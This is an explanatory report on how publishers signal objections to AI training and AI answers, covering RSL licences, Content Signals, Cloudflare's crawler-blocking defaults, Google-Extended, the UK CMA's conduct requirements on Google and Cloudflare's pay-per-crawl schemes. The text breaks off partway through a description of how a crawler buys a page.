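Really Simple Licensing (RSL) puts the terms in a separate file. The site adds a line to robots.txt that begins with "License:" and gives the full address of a machine-readable licence. A site can also link the licence from an HTTP header or a web page, or embed it in the page itself. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025), published on December 10, requires crawlers to read the licence before they fetch or process anything else. The central part of the newspaper's licence would be:

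```
<content url="/">
  <license>
    <permits type="usage">search</permits>
  </license>
</content>
```

Under Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a licence that lists permitted uses excludes all others, so it refuses training unless the list covers it. A prohibition overrides any permission it conflicts with. RSL takes the terms `search`, `ai-input` and `ai-train` from Content Signals and adds broader ones, such as `ai-all` for any use by AI systems. A licence can also limit use by country or type of user, set a price, or require the user to submit audit or provenance reports.

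By default, a crawler operator must check at least every 30 days whether the licence has changed. Content Signals and the IETF drafts don't require this.

The specification's editors come from publishers and platforms such as Condé Nast, Ziff Davis, O'Reilly Media and Yahoo, from the content delivery network Fastly, and from the RSL Collective, the group behind the format. RSL's listed supporters include Akamai, Cloudflare, Creative Commons and Reddit. The RSL Technical Steering Committee (2025) reported more than 1,500 endorsing organisations.

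### One wish in three formats

All three formats can express "index me, do not train on me", but they attach different meanings to it.

| | Content Signals | IETF drafts | RSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the newspaper writes | `search=yes, ai-train=no` | `search=y, train-ai=n` | A licence that permits only `search` |
| Training it refuses | Any AI model | Generative models, except those used only for search | All training |
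| AI-written answers | No preference stated | No preference stated | Refused |
| On an aggregator's copy | Lost | Lost | Kept if the licence is embedded and the aggregator leaves it in |

Content Signals is the easiest format to write but the vaguest. It doesn't specify whether a search engine may train a ranking model on a page marked `search=yes, ai-train=no`. The IETF drafts allow this, and they have no category that lets a site object to all machine learning.

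Under RSL, the newspaper cannot leave its position on AI answers unstated. A licence that permits only `search` also prohibits AI answers. If the newspaper instead prohibits only `ai-train`, the specification's examples suggest that AI answers remain allowed. RSL also requires the most work from a crawler, which has to find, download and interpret a second file.

### Older and smaller signals

Publishers have at least ten ways to state an objection to AI training, according to *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by IPTC, a news industry standards body. The art site DeviantArt coined the tags `noai` and `noimageai` in 2022. They go in a page's code or in the headers sent with an image, and no standards body has adopted them.

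A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) developed the TDM (text and data mining) Reservation Protocol in response to European copyright law. According to Quinn (2025), a site can use the protocol through a file on the site, an HTTP header or a tag in the page. *Rights Reservation*, guidance from the academic publishers' trade association STM, includes a sample file that sets `tdm-reservation` to 1 and links to a policy where a developer can look for a licence.

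Individual companies have extended two older search tags to AI. Microsoft honours `noarchive` for Bing and Copilot, and Google applies `nosnippet` to its AI Overviews and AI Mode. These tags affect AI answers more than training, and `nosnippet` also removes the excerpt from ordinary search results.

### Who uses the signals

In a study of startup websites that appeared in November 2026, Mehri and colleagues found a Content-Signal line on 26 of 569 sites (4.6%). They had not planned this count in advance and present it only as a description. Only one file in the sample contained the markers that Cloudflare puts around text it manages, so at least 25 of the lines came from somewhere else, perhaps the owner, a web developer or a template.

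The rate among news publishers is similar. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal* lists 21 of 502 publishers, or 4.2%, and all 21 allow search and refuse training. Seventeen leave `ai-input` blank, as Cloudflare does in the files it manages, though some of them may have chosen those settings themselves. Of the other four, *The Atlantic* and Norway's *Dagbladet* refuse the use of their content in AI answers, while Sweden's SVT and the Dutch *Nederlands Dagblad* allow it.

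Cloudflare's own count is much larger. In September 2025 it announced that it would add `search=yes, ai-train=no` to the more than 3.8 million domains where its customers had switched on managed robots.txt. These owners had chosen to refuse training, but Cloudflare decided on the wording. It later added `use=reference` without asking them, though they can switch the feature off.

The other formats are rare. Among the 502 publishers in IPTC's *RSL — License*, only *Bild* and *The Guardian* had an RSL line, despite RSL's long list of endorsements. Nine publishers in IPTC's broader survey had the site file for the TDM Reservation Protocol, while about 38% disallowed GPTBot by name.

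### Which companies have agreed to obey

In its 2025 announcement, Cloudflare named no AI company that had agreed to follow Content Signals, and it warned that some companies might ignore them. Rijo reported that Microsoft aims, from early 2027, to support Cloudflare's newer way of stating a preference against training.

AI crawlers "theoretically" comply with RSL's terms, according to UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia site, but none of the twelve supporters featured on RSL's website is a major developer of AI models. Yahoo, one of RSL's backers, has bought a collective licence for content used in its AI search (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The licence is a contract with a different body, the Internet Licensing Collective, and doesn't commit Yahoo's crawlers to reading other sites' RSL files.

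No company has committed to following the IETF drafts either, and Illyes's work on them doesn't bind his employer, Google. But the European Union's AI Code of Practice could lead to such commitments. W3C (2025) slides point out that AI companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to follow robots.txt "and any subsequent version". The attachment draft would update the robots.txt standard, so if the IETF approves it, signatories would probably have to read Content-Usage lines as well. They also promise to comply with other appropriate machine-readable protocols. According to IPTC, the European Commission has held a consultation that will lead to a list of generally agreed ones.

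### Whether a signal matters if nobody has to read it

The main objection to all these formats is that another line in robots.txt adds nothing if AI companies can ignore it. Digiday made this point about the licensing standards, which have no real enforcement. Keller and Thomson acknowledge the same limit in their own vocabulary, writing that a recipient "has a choice whether to follow those preferences".

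Supporters reply that a clear statement has legal weight. Cloudflare's policy text states that every restriction is an express reservation of rights under European copyright law. RSL's founders believe that their terms will be enforceable. Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard* reports that one founder, Doug Leeds, pointed to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement as evidence of what is at stake, but that case concerned pirated books, not web pages with posted terms. The law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing*, calls this area of law unsettled and suggests that AI companies may want licences for training to avoid the risk.

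A signal is more useful as proof of notice. If a crawler fetches robots.txt and then the hospital story, the newspaper's log records both requests, and a dated copy of the file shows what the newspaper asked for. The crawler's operator can then hardly claim not to have known. But the newspaper still has to show that the operator trained on the story, which the log can't prove.

A section of Keller and Thomson's draft would require a developer that complies with training preferences to pass them on when it distributes the model. The developer would either describe the preferences attached to the training data or state which uses of the model are consistent with them. The working group has not decided whether to keep this section.

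## Cloudflare's default blocking of AI crawlers

A crawler's operator can ignore a preference signal, but a network block lets the site or its content delivery network refuse to send the page. Many site owners leave blocking to Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains. Cloudflare's default settings for new sites therefore affect what crawlers can read on a large part of the web, and the company has revised them repeatedly since 2025.

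### How a network block works

A site that joins Cloudflare points its domain name at Cloudflare's servers, so requests for its pages arrive there first. When GPTBot requests the newspaper's hospital story, Cloudflare's server identifies the visitor, looks up the newspaper's setting for that kind of visitor, and either delivers the page or refuses. A refused request never reaches the newspaper's own server, so the record of the visit is in Cloudflare's logs.

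A crawler's IP address is better evidence of who runs it than its user agent is. An impostor can't easily fake an address, because the reply would go to the address's real owner. But a small operator may rent cloud servers whose addresses later pass to another tenant, and an assistant running in someone's browser shares that person's address.

Web Bot Auth, a proposal under discussion at the IETF, uses cryptographic signatures to identify crawlers. A crawler's operator creates two matching keys, publishes one on its own domain and keeps the other secret. For each request, the crawler uses the secret key to sign details such as the site's name and an expiry time. Cloudflare fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches. A scraper without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, and the expiry time limits how long a stolen signature can be used. The signature proves who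 sent the request, but not what the sender will do with the page.

Bots that run through intermediaries are harder to identify. One platform may run bots for thousands of customers, and a site owner who trusts the platform may not trust every customer. Lee and Becker propose that the platform add a line to each request that names the customer and, optionally, states how the customer will use the content.

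According to Cloudflare's documentation page *Block AI Bots*, each block applies to the recognised bots in a category and to unverified bots that Cloudflare places there. A site owner who blocks training crawlers therefore relies partly on Cloudflare's guess about which unverified bots belong in that category.

A blocked crawler normally receives the error code 403, "Forbidden", instead of the page. Since August 2025, Cloudflare's customers have also been able to send a customised 402 response, according to PPC Land. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wants the 402 response to include a price, so that a crawler can pay a fraction of a cent and get the page (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*).

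### What "Verified" means

Cloudflare keeps a directory of Verified bots. To get a bot listed, an operator has to show that it identifies itself honestly and doesn't abuse its access. Until July 2026, Cloudflare let Verified bots in by default. Now a Verified bot gets in only if the site owner allows its category. A newspaper that allows search crawlers but blocks training crawlers, for example, keeps out even Verified training crawlers. Lee and Becker write that Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default and denies Verified status to any bot that reproduces content in full.

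A bot can lose its trusted status by hiding its identity as well as by abusing content signals. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from the list in 2025 over disputed claims of undeclared crawling. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth". It would plausibly deter a company that wants to crawl openly, but not a scraper that already disguises itself as a browser, since that scraper has no trusted status to lose.

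### The defaults from 2024 to August 2026

Cloudflare's first AI block was a free setting that site owners had to turn on. The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* dates it to July 2024, while a press release from Cloudflare (2025) gives September. More than one million customers had used it by July 2025. In December 2024 Cloudflare added Robotcop, a tool that lets owners enforce the requests in their robots.txt files by turning them into firewall rules.

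On July 1, 2025, Cloudflare announced that it was the first internet infrastructure provider to block AI crawlers "by default". According to the same press release, Cloudflare would ask the owner of every new domain, at sign-up, whether to allow AI crawlers, but would not ask owners already on its network. The new default was therefore a required choice for new domains, which is milder than automatic blocking, and many accounts of the announcement are easy to misread on this point.

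A year later Cloudflare replaced the single switch with separate settings for search, agent and training bots. Owners could allow each category, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages where Cloudflare's software detected adverts. Cloudflare also announced a real default block for new domains. From September 15, 2026, it would keep training crawlers and agents off pages with adverts but let search crawlers in. Lee and Becker reason that an advert shows the owner meant people to see the page, and that search crawlers are the bots most likely to send people there.

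The part of the plan covering AI agents would have affected readers directly. If a reader asked ChatGPT to open the hospital story and the page carried adverts, Cloudflare would have refused the request unless the newspaper had changed its settings. The commentary *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults* points out that this would have switched off live AI answers on the pages that earn their owners money.

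The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026) and Southern's *Cloudflare's AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* (2026) report that the defaults would also cover every existing free user who had not changed their settings. Cloudflare's changelog entry, *New options to manage AI traffic*, mentions the defaults only for new domains and says that all customers could opt out before September 15.

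Cloudflare revised the plan before it took effect. *Say it once*, a post by Lee dated August 21, 2026, explains that new customers will see a checkbox at sign-up labeled "I monetize from pages with ads on this domain". If they tick it, their site will disallow training by default; otherwise, Cloudflare will add no blocks. Owners can change the settings later either way.

For a site without adverts, the July and August versions have the same effect, because the July block applied only to pages with adverts. If an owner runs adverts and leaves the box unticked, Cloudflare's July software would have found the adverts and blocked the bots, while the August version leaves the site open to them. For owners who tick the box, the August version covers more pages, because its robots.txt rules apply to the whole site.

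### What applied after September 15, 2026

Accounts published around the deadline conflict. Cloudflare's documentation still described the July plan on August 27, six days after Lee's post. Lacsina's *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today* reported on the morning of September 15 that the plan was taking effect, including for existing free customers. Cloudflare announced its "Disallow AI Training" setting later that day. Harper's *Cloudflare Just Gave AI Training Bots the Middle Finger* (2026) describes the accompanying recommended settings for new sites with adverts, which admit search engines, block training, and block agents on pages where Cloudflare detects adverts.

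The newest description of the setting, Cloudflare's *robots.txt setting* (October 8), still lists mixed-use crawlers as exempt from the network block. Cloudflare also writes the refusal into robots.txt if the site owner turns on its robots.txt feature.

| Customer | Starting position after September 15, 2026 |
|---|---|
| New, reports income from adverts | Training disallowed; the recommended settings also block agents on pages with adverts |
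| New, reports none | No blocks |
| Existing, free plan, never chose | Unclear: the July plan covered this group, but Lee's August post doesn't mention switching it |
| Existing, paid plan | The customer's own earlier choices |

The third row matters most for estimating how much of the web closed to AI crawlers in September, because it may cover millions of sites. Lee mentions existing customers only in connection with Cloudflare's older robots.txt service, whose users would get a prompt to review their preferences. Owners on the free plan can check their own site's setting in their dashboard. A researcher would have to request pages under a training crawler's name and see which sites block the requests, and even then couldn't easily tell whether the block was Cloudflare's default or the owner's choice.

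Paying customers who had already blocked training faced a different change in July. Cloudflare planned to extend their block to Googlebot and similar crawlers, but later dropped that part.

### How Bot Preference Sync writes robots.txt

Cloudflare's other August change concerns sites whose robots.txt rules don't match what they block at the network level. Liu and colleagues' test of popular sites showed that such mismatches are common. Lee writes that some crawlers treat a mismatch as a reason to ignore the owner's preferences or try to get around the block.

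Bot Preference Sync removes the mismatch by generating robots.txt from the owner's dashboard settings for search, agents and training. For each setting that restricts access, Cloudflare writes Disallow rules naming the bots it has placed in that category. It puts these rules above the site's existing robots.txt text, which it leaves in place. Cloudflare periodically updates the names from BotBase, its database of known bots. The feature is on by default for new customers, and owners on any plan can turn it off.

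With the automatic list, a newspaper that refuses the whole training category no longer has to track new crawlers, but Cloudflare can change a site's public requests to crawlers without any action by its owner. If Cloudflare decides that a search bot also collects training data, the bot's name can appear in the robots.txt of every synced site that refuses training.

Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, objects that three settings can't express a policy for individual crawlers, although the title concedes part of Cloudflare's case. Publishers with licences run into this limit first. Suppose the newspaper has sold OpenAI access to its stories and added a rule that admits GPTBot. With the sync on and training disallowed, its file would contain both of these groups:

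```
# BEGIN Cloudflare Bot Preference Sync
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
# END Cloudflare Bot Preference Sync

User-agent: GPTBot
Allow: /
```

Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler combines all the groups that carry its name, so the Allow rule takes precedence here and the file permits GPTBot to fetch the story. Cloudflare's network block would still stop it unless the newspaper had also made an exception there. Lee acknowledges that the sync doesn't read custom rules, and advises customers with special arrangements to turn it off and write their own file.

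The sync can also add a legal claim in a site owner's name, because Cloudflare includes its Content Signals text whenever the feature writes rules, and that text reserves rights under European copyright law. The owner of a small recipe site might tick the box about adverts without having thought about copyright in Europe.

The feature makes robots.txt a more accurate record of what sites block, but researchers can rely on it less to infer what site owners want. If the number of files that disallow GPTBot keeps rising after August 2026, some of the increase may come from Cloudflare's software rather than from new decisions by publishers. Researchers can distinguish the two by checking for the comment lines around the generated rules.

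### Why the default decides for so many sites

Most website owners have never stated a view on AI crawlers. In July 2025, only 37% of the 10,000 most popular domains in Cloudflare's data had a robots.txt file, and 7.8% of those files disallowed GPTBot, which amounts to fewer than 3 in 100 of the domains. Popular sites are also the most likely to have staff who consider the question. Similarly, for the artists Liu and colleagues studied, the hosting company's default usually determined whether AI crawlers were blocked.

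A site owner who hasn't chosen a setting may consent to AI crawling, object to it or not know about it, but a default has to treat the silence as one of these. Cloudflare's July 2026 plan would have treated it as a refusal wherever Cloudflare found adverts, while the August version treats an unticked box as permission. Owners could override either default, but those who never open the dashboard get whichever one Cloudflare has set at the time.

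Each choice has a reasonable defence. Lee gives the example of an online shop that wants models to train on its pages so that a chatbot recommends its sofas. A default block would hurt that shop, and its owner might never learn why. Dries Buytaert, founder of the publishing software Drupal, supported the 2025 policy. He argued that large sites can afford to detect crawlers or negotiate licences, but most creators can do neither, so they have little protection without a default in their favour.

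Blocking may also reduce traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and The Wharton School in which news publishers that disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. If blocking is a default setting of a web hosting account, the site owner may lose traffic without having chosen to block crawlers.

Sorting sites by advertising income could also produce the dataset bias in the hospital example. The newspaper depends on advertising and will probably tick the box, while the hospital company's press office starts with no blocks. Cloudflare's example file refuses CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, so the newspaper's new stories would also stay out of Common Crawl's archive.

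Prince said in December 2025 that Cloudflare had blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots since July 1. That total is a poor measure of how much text the blocks kept out of training sets, because a blocked bot may request the same page many times.

### Cloudflare as gatekeeper

Cloudflare classifies bots, sets the default for new sites, sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, and keeps the logs of blocked requests. It therefore has an interest in how it classifies bots. When it labels a bot a training crawler, the operator loses access to every site on the network that refuses training, and has a new reason to pay through Cloudflare's marketplace. Cloudflare also publishes much of the data that journalists and researchers use to judge whether AI crawling is a problem.

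Outsiders can check some of Cloudflare's bot classifications in its public directory, which lists Verified bots and their categories. BotBase offers a fuller, searchable view, but only to customers of Cloudflare's Enterprise bot-management product. Free customers can't easily find out which unverified bots Cloudflare has blocked or why. Lee and Becker promise bot operators a tool to help ensure that Cloudflare represents their bots accurately, but Cloudflare still makes the decision.

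Prince answers concerns about Cloudflare's power by saying that customers can go elsewhere. Signing up takes five minutes, he told The Verge's Decoder podcast, and "It takes 30 seconds to leave". According to Rijo, Prince says this keeps Cloudflare in check. It is a fair reply for site owners who pay attention, since they can change any setting or move to a rival network. It helps less with owners who don't know the setting exists.

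The reply doesn't help crawler operators. A small AI developer has no Cloudflare contract to cancel, and it can't persuade a fifth of the web's domains to move. Lee and Becker concede some of this, writing that their system of trust may not extend beyond users "who can afford to be identifiable" and that small sources of traffic need privacy.

Others would like Cloudflare to use its influence. The programmer Simon Willison, who has long thought Google's mixed-use crawler unfair to site owners and rival model developers, wondered in July whether Cloudflare had enough influence to make Google reconsider. The Next Web doubted that one company could repair the bargain between publishers and AI firms, partly because rivals could get around the blocks. By September 15 Cloudflare had dropped its plan to block Googlebot.

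## Googlebot and crawlers that serve both search and training

A newspaper loses little by blocking GPTBot, but if it blocks Googlebot, which also collects text to train Google's Gemini models, its stories disappear from Google Search. The block also applies to Google Images, Video, News and Discover. Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot also serve both search and training, but they matter less to publishers because Apple and Microsoft send them far fewer readers.

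### Pages that Google can reach and its rivals can't

Few site owners are willing to give up search to keep their pages out of AI training. About 17% of the sites on Cloudflare's network refuse AI training, but under 1% refuse search, according to Rijo. Many pages that are closed to OpenAI and Anthropic therefore stay open to Google.

Cloudflare has published two estimates of the size of this gap. In December 2025 it estimated that Google saw 3.2 times as many pages as OpenAI, based on a sample of the web pages that crawlers fetched from its network in October and November. Googlebot had fetched 11.6% of the sampled pages and GPTBot 3.6%. In July 2026 Cloudflare wrote that the largest search engine had access to "about 2X more information than leading AI companies", as quoted in Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*.

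The two figures don't show that Google's lead shrank, because the first compares Google with one company and the second with a group. Both describe only sites that use Cloudflare. Cloudflare says the gap exists because site owners can't refuse AI without risking their place in search, but some of it probably exists because a search engine needs to cover as much of the web as it can, while a developer collecting training text can stop when it has enough. The figures also measure what Googlebot fetched, which is more than what Google trained on.

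Even so, each newspaper that blocks training crawlers at the network level widens Google's lead over its competitors in access to pages. Lee and Becker argue that this also gives newer companies a reason to crawl evasively, since a crawler that identifies itself honestly gets fewer pages than Googlebot does.

### Google-Extended

Willison's complaint about Google's shared crawler overlooks an option that Google has offered since September 2023. The newspaper can refuse training without leaving Search by adding a second name to robots.txt:

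```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

Google-Extended is a name with no crawler of its own. Google fetches pages under its existing user agents and uses the name only to control permissions. "Disallow: /" tells an ordinary crawler not to request the page. When the rule is applied to Google-Extended, Googlebot still requests the hospital story and stores a copy, but the rule limits what Google may do with that copy. No request carries the name Google-Extended, so it never appears in the newspaper's server log and no firewall can block it. Engadget's article wrongly describes it as a separate crawler.

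The rule covers two uses. The first is training future versions of the Gemini models behind the Gemini apps and the Gemini service on Vertex AI, Google's platform for business customers. The second is grounding in those same products, which means giving the model passages from Google's search index so that it can base its answers on them. Google says the rule doesn't affect whether a site appears in Search or how it ranks.

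Because one name in robots.txt covers both uses, a newspaper can't ask Google to cite its stories in the Gemini app but keep them out of Gemini's training. OpenAI allows this choice by using separate crawlers. Google has argued to the British competition regulator that combining the two uses prevents free-riding, in which publishers get traffic from AI answers but withhold the text needed to build the models.

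Google-Extended also helps only the owners who know about it. Longpre and colleagues found that in April 2024 far more text was closed to OpenAI's crawlers than to Google's AI crawler, so much of Google's advantage at that time came from owners who had refused OpenAI by name but not Google.

### AI answers inside Search

The main gap in Google-Extended is that it does not cover Google Search. AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the links, and AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of Search, count as search features. Search Engine Journal notes that Google-Extended never controlled whether a site's content could appear in them. Until 2026, a newspaper that wanted to stay out of them had to use the `nosnippet` tag or leave Google Search.

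On June 3, 2026, Google began testing a new setting in Search Console, its free tool for site owners. The setting lets owners include their site in AI search features or exclude it, and sites are included by default, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. Google promises in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* not to use the choice as a ranking signal in the rest of Search. An excluded site gets no visits from the AI features.

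By autumn 2026 the newspaper could refuse Google in the following ways.

| What Google does with the hospital story | How the newspaper refuses | What else it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Lists it in Search | Disallow or block Googlebot | Almost all its search traffic |
| Trains future Gemini models on it | Disallow Google-Extended | Links from answers in the Gemini apps |
| Uses it for answers in the Gemini apps and Vertex AI | Disallow Google-Extended | Links from those answers |
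| Uses it for AI Overviews and AI Mode | Exclude the site in Search Console, or use `nosnippet` | Links from AI answers; with `nosnippet`, the ordinary excerpt too |
| Keeps what existing models learned from it | No way to refuse | |

Google intends to support a shared, machine-readable signal against AI training, according to an October 30, 2026 entry in the *Changelog* for its crawling documentation. One line in robots.txt could then address several companies, instead of a separate name for each. For now, Google-Extended remains the documented method.

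### How Cloudflare's plan changed between July and September 2026

Cloudflare's blocks on AI training had exempted Googlebot, because blocking it would have hurt customers' search traffic. On July 1, 2026, Lee and Becker announced that this exemption would end on September 15. Cloudflare would then judge each crawler by everything it does and apply the strictest rule that fits. Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot all collect training data, so any site that blocked training would block all three, even if it allowed search. Lee and Becker urged companies with mixed-use crawlers to split them into separate bots for search, training and agents.

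According to Search Engine Journal, the rule would have mainly affected site owners who had turned on Cloudflare's "Block AI bots" setting and never returned to their settings. A newspaper that turned it on in 2025 to keep its stories out of ChatGPT could have disappeared from Google's search results in September 2026. Customers could opt out beforehand if they noticed Cloudflare's warnings.

The plan pressured Google by putting Cloudflare's own customers at risk. Google would have lost some pages from a very large index, while those customers would have lost most of their search visitors. That imbalance probably helps explain why Cloudflare offered a way out seven weeks later.

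On August 21 Lee listed four conditions under which a crawler that serves both search and training could avoid the block:

1. It respects a "no training" preference in robots.txt, through any mechanism.
2. Its operator gives site owners a way to opt out of AI summaries.
3. Its operator shows owners which of their pages it made available for training, address by address, along with figures on how the pages did in search.
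4. Its operator can show publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's ordinary search results.

Cloudflare would use Radar, its public data site, to track which operators met the conditions, and would keep blocking the rest. Google was already close to meeting the first two, with Google-Extended and the setting it had begun testing in June. It would have to do something new to meet the third, and to meet the fourth it would have to provide evidence instead of the assurances it had given so far.

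On September 15 Cloudflare labelled the mixed-use crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft "Accountable". Its announcement, *Have it both ways* (2026), presents the label as part of a model shared with the three companies. Cloudflare also added a "Disallow AI Training" setting and converted existing training blocks to it. Based on Rijo's account, the choices for training are now as follows.

| Cloudflare's training setting | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot | Training-only crawlers such as GPTBot |
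|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Admitted for search, with a preference against training in robots.txt | Refused |
| Block on pages with ads | Refused on those pages, for search too | Refused on those pages |
| Block | Refused everywhere, for search too | Refused everywhere |

The last two rows can mislead owners who remember the older settings, in which "Block" stopped only training crawlers and did not affect Googlebot. An owner who picks "Block" now, expecting the old behaviour, removes the site from Google, Apple and Microsoft search.

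Cloudflare wanted Google to split its crawler, but Google kept a single one. Cloudflare did get companies that together run most Western web search to accept its label, and it received a promise of more information for site owners. Microsoft's support is not due until early 2027, so a site that chose "Disallow AI Training" in September admits Bingbot for months before Microsoft reads the robots.txt rule.

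### What the owner can verify

Under "Disallow AI Training", Cloudflare doesn't send the hospital story to GPTBot, so the newspaper doesn't need to trust OpenAI about GPTBot's requests. Googlebot still receives the whole story. Google stores a copy for search, and only Google's own systems keep that copy out of Gemini's training.

Cloudflare says it will report on each operator's conduct and block crawlers that ignore the preference. It can see which pages a crawler requests and what the site's robots.txt contained at the time. But, as with Content Signals, it can't observe training, so it would learn of a breach only through a leak, a lawsuit or the operator's admission.

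The page-level reports in Lee's third condition would help with part of this. The newspaper could look up the hospital story's address and see whether Google had made it available for training. That could reveal ordinary mistakes, such as a blog subdomain whose robots.txt has no Google-Extended rule, or stories published before anyone added the rule. If a report lists a page even though the newspaper had refused training when Googlebot fetched it, the newspaper has dated evidence to take to Google.

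A clean report would prove much less, because Google would compile it itself. A list of the newspaper's own addresses also wouldn't show copies on aggregators' sites or in datasets that Google got elsewhere. A page "made available" for training may never have been used to train a model.

Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes reports, first released to a subset of sites, that show how often a site's pages appear in AI Overviews, AI Mode and similar features. The newspaper can use these reports to learn how many people saw the hospital story cited in an AI answer, but they contain no information about training.

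### The UK's requirements on Google

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone further than any other regulator on this issue. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which legally allows the CMA to set rules for the company's conduct. On June 3, 2026, the day Google announced its Search Console setting, the CMA imposed the duties set out in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

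Google must let publishers keep content it collects for Search out of its generative AI, both inside and outside Search. The duty covers training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular job) and grounding. For grounding inside Search, publishers must be able to choose by directory or by individual page. Google may not demote a site in ordinary results for using these controls, and may not retaliate in other countries. It must also explain the controls publicly, report impressions and clicks from AI features, and credit its sources clearly.

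Most of the duties took effect on December 3, 2026, and Google has until March 2027 to add the page-level control. The rules protect publishers from any country, but only when their content is used in AI output shown to users in the UK.

Google opposed several of these duties during the consultation. It said page-level controls would force it to crawl sites constantly, and that a control over fine-tuning could make Search worse at judging the relevance of the excluded pages. It also complained that the rules could "place Google under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". The CMA replied that it had seen no evidence of extra crawling, and that the risk to ranking was manageable. Google later told the CMA that both controls were feasible, and that it would not use content refused through Google-Extended to fine-tune the models it uses only for AI answers in Search. Google-Extended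 had not previously covered those models.

The requirement has two limits. First, Google doesn't have to remove anything its models learned before a publisher refused. Second, the CMA bars Google from getting refused content by other routes, such as paying another company to crawl the site, but it makes an exception for open-source datasets. Many publishers objected that Google could use this exception to ignore their choices. The CMA answered that anyone can use such datasets, so they give Google no special benefit from its position in search. That reasoning is sound under competition law, but it does little to help the newspaper if a public archive already holds the hospital story.

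#### Whether Google should split its crawler

Cloudflare and publishers including the BBC, the Guardian Media Group and DMG Media wanted the CMA to make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI. A publisher could then block the AI crawler at the network level and check its own logs to see how often each crawler visited. Google called the idea an extreme structural remedy with high costs and no tangible benefit for consumers. Microsoft, which runs a mixed-use crawler itself, also objected, telling the CMA that the requirement would be disproportionate.

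The CMA found the two approaches comparably effective and chose the cheaper one. Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, according to figures the CMA cites, so a second crawler covering the same pages would be expensive. It would also slightly increase the load on a very large number of sites.

The CMA's better argument is that separate crawlers would not remove the need to trust Google. The search crawler would still fetch the hospital story, and Google could still pass that copy to the team training Gemini, so someone would have to inspect Google's internal systems either way. Supporters of separation can reply that a crawler's name in a log would at least record why each copy was made, and that rivals with separate crawlers already accept being blocked. But splitting Googlebot would not give the newspaper the certainty it gets from blocking GPTBot.

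Unlike publishers and Cloudflare, the CMA can carry out that inspection. Google must report to it every six months in the first year and explain how it has avoided circumventing publishers' choices. The CMA can demand internal information, order expert reports and open investigations. It declined to require an independent audit at the start, which Cloudflare and several publishers' groups had requested and Google had resisted. The detailed reports will be confidential, and the CMA expects Google to publish only a summary or an edited version.

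The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) argued that the CMA's draft rules would fail because they didn't address the causes of Google's market power. Other respondents said AI Overviews had become too prominent for publishers to risk leaving them. The CMA has said it will bring forward work on a fair exchange of value between Google and publishers if the controls don't help enough.

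### The European Commission's investigation

In December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal case on the same conduct under the EU's general competition rules, announced in *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*. The Commission is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers, including the newspaper's choice between AI answers and search traffic. It is also examining whether Google gives itself privileged access to content that developers of rival models can't get, which is the gap that Cloudflare tried to measure.

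The case also covers YouTube. The Commission is concerned that Google trains its models on uploaded videos without paying their creators appropriately, according to *Formal investigation and alleged anti-competitive practices*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire, due on August 28, asking whether they planned to use Google's June AI opt-out and what would persuade them to. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, describes the dilemma this creates. Publishers that stay in risk a summary answering the reader's question without a click, while those that leave give up space in the part of the page that readers increasingly see first. Low take-up would therefore be hard to interpret, since publishers might be content with AI answers or might feel unable to refuse them.

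In August 2026 a French press trade association asked France's competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). On October 29 five French publisher groups announced a complaint to the European Commission about AI Overviews, which had launched in France on July 22, and AI Mode. Their public statement gives no traffic figures and the complaint itself is unpublished, so outsiders can't yet assess its evidence (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The Commission's investigation was still open at the end of October. It could lead to binding changes to Google's practices or fines of up to 10% of the company's global annual revenue.

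## Pay Per Crawl and Pay Per Use

A newspaper can block GPTBot to keep its new stories away from OpenAI's training crawler, or let it in for free, but it earns nothing either way. Cloudflare launched Pay Per Crawl on July 1, 2025 so that site owners could set a price instead. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) explains that selling access to an AI company had until then required knowing the right people and negotiating a one-off deal, which is out of reach for publishers without scale and bargaining power.

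A year later, Cloudflare began turning the scheme into Pay Per Use, under which a publisher earns money when an AI service uses a page, regardless of how often the service's crawler fetched it. Both schemes were still in beta in autumn 2026.

### How a crawler buys a page

Before a crawler can pay for pages, its operator must open a Cloudflare account, connect it to the payment company Stripe, and register the key that lets Cloudflare verify the crawler's signed requests. Suppose the newspaper charges $0.01 a page and a registered crawler requests the hospital story.

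1. The crawler sends a signed request for the page.
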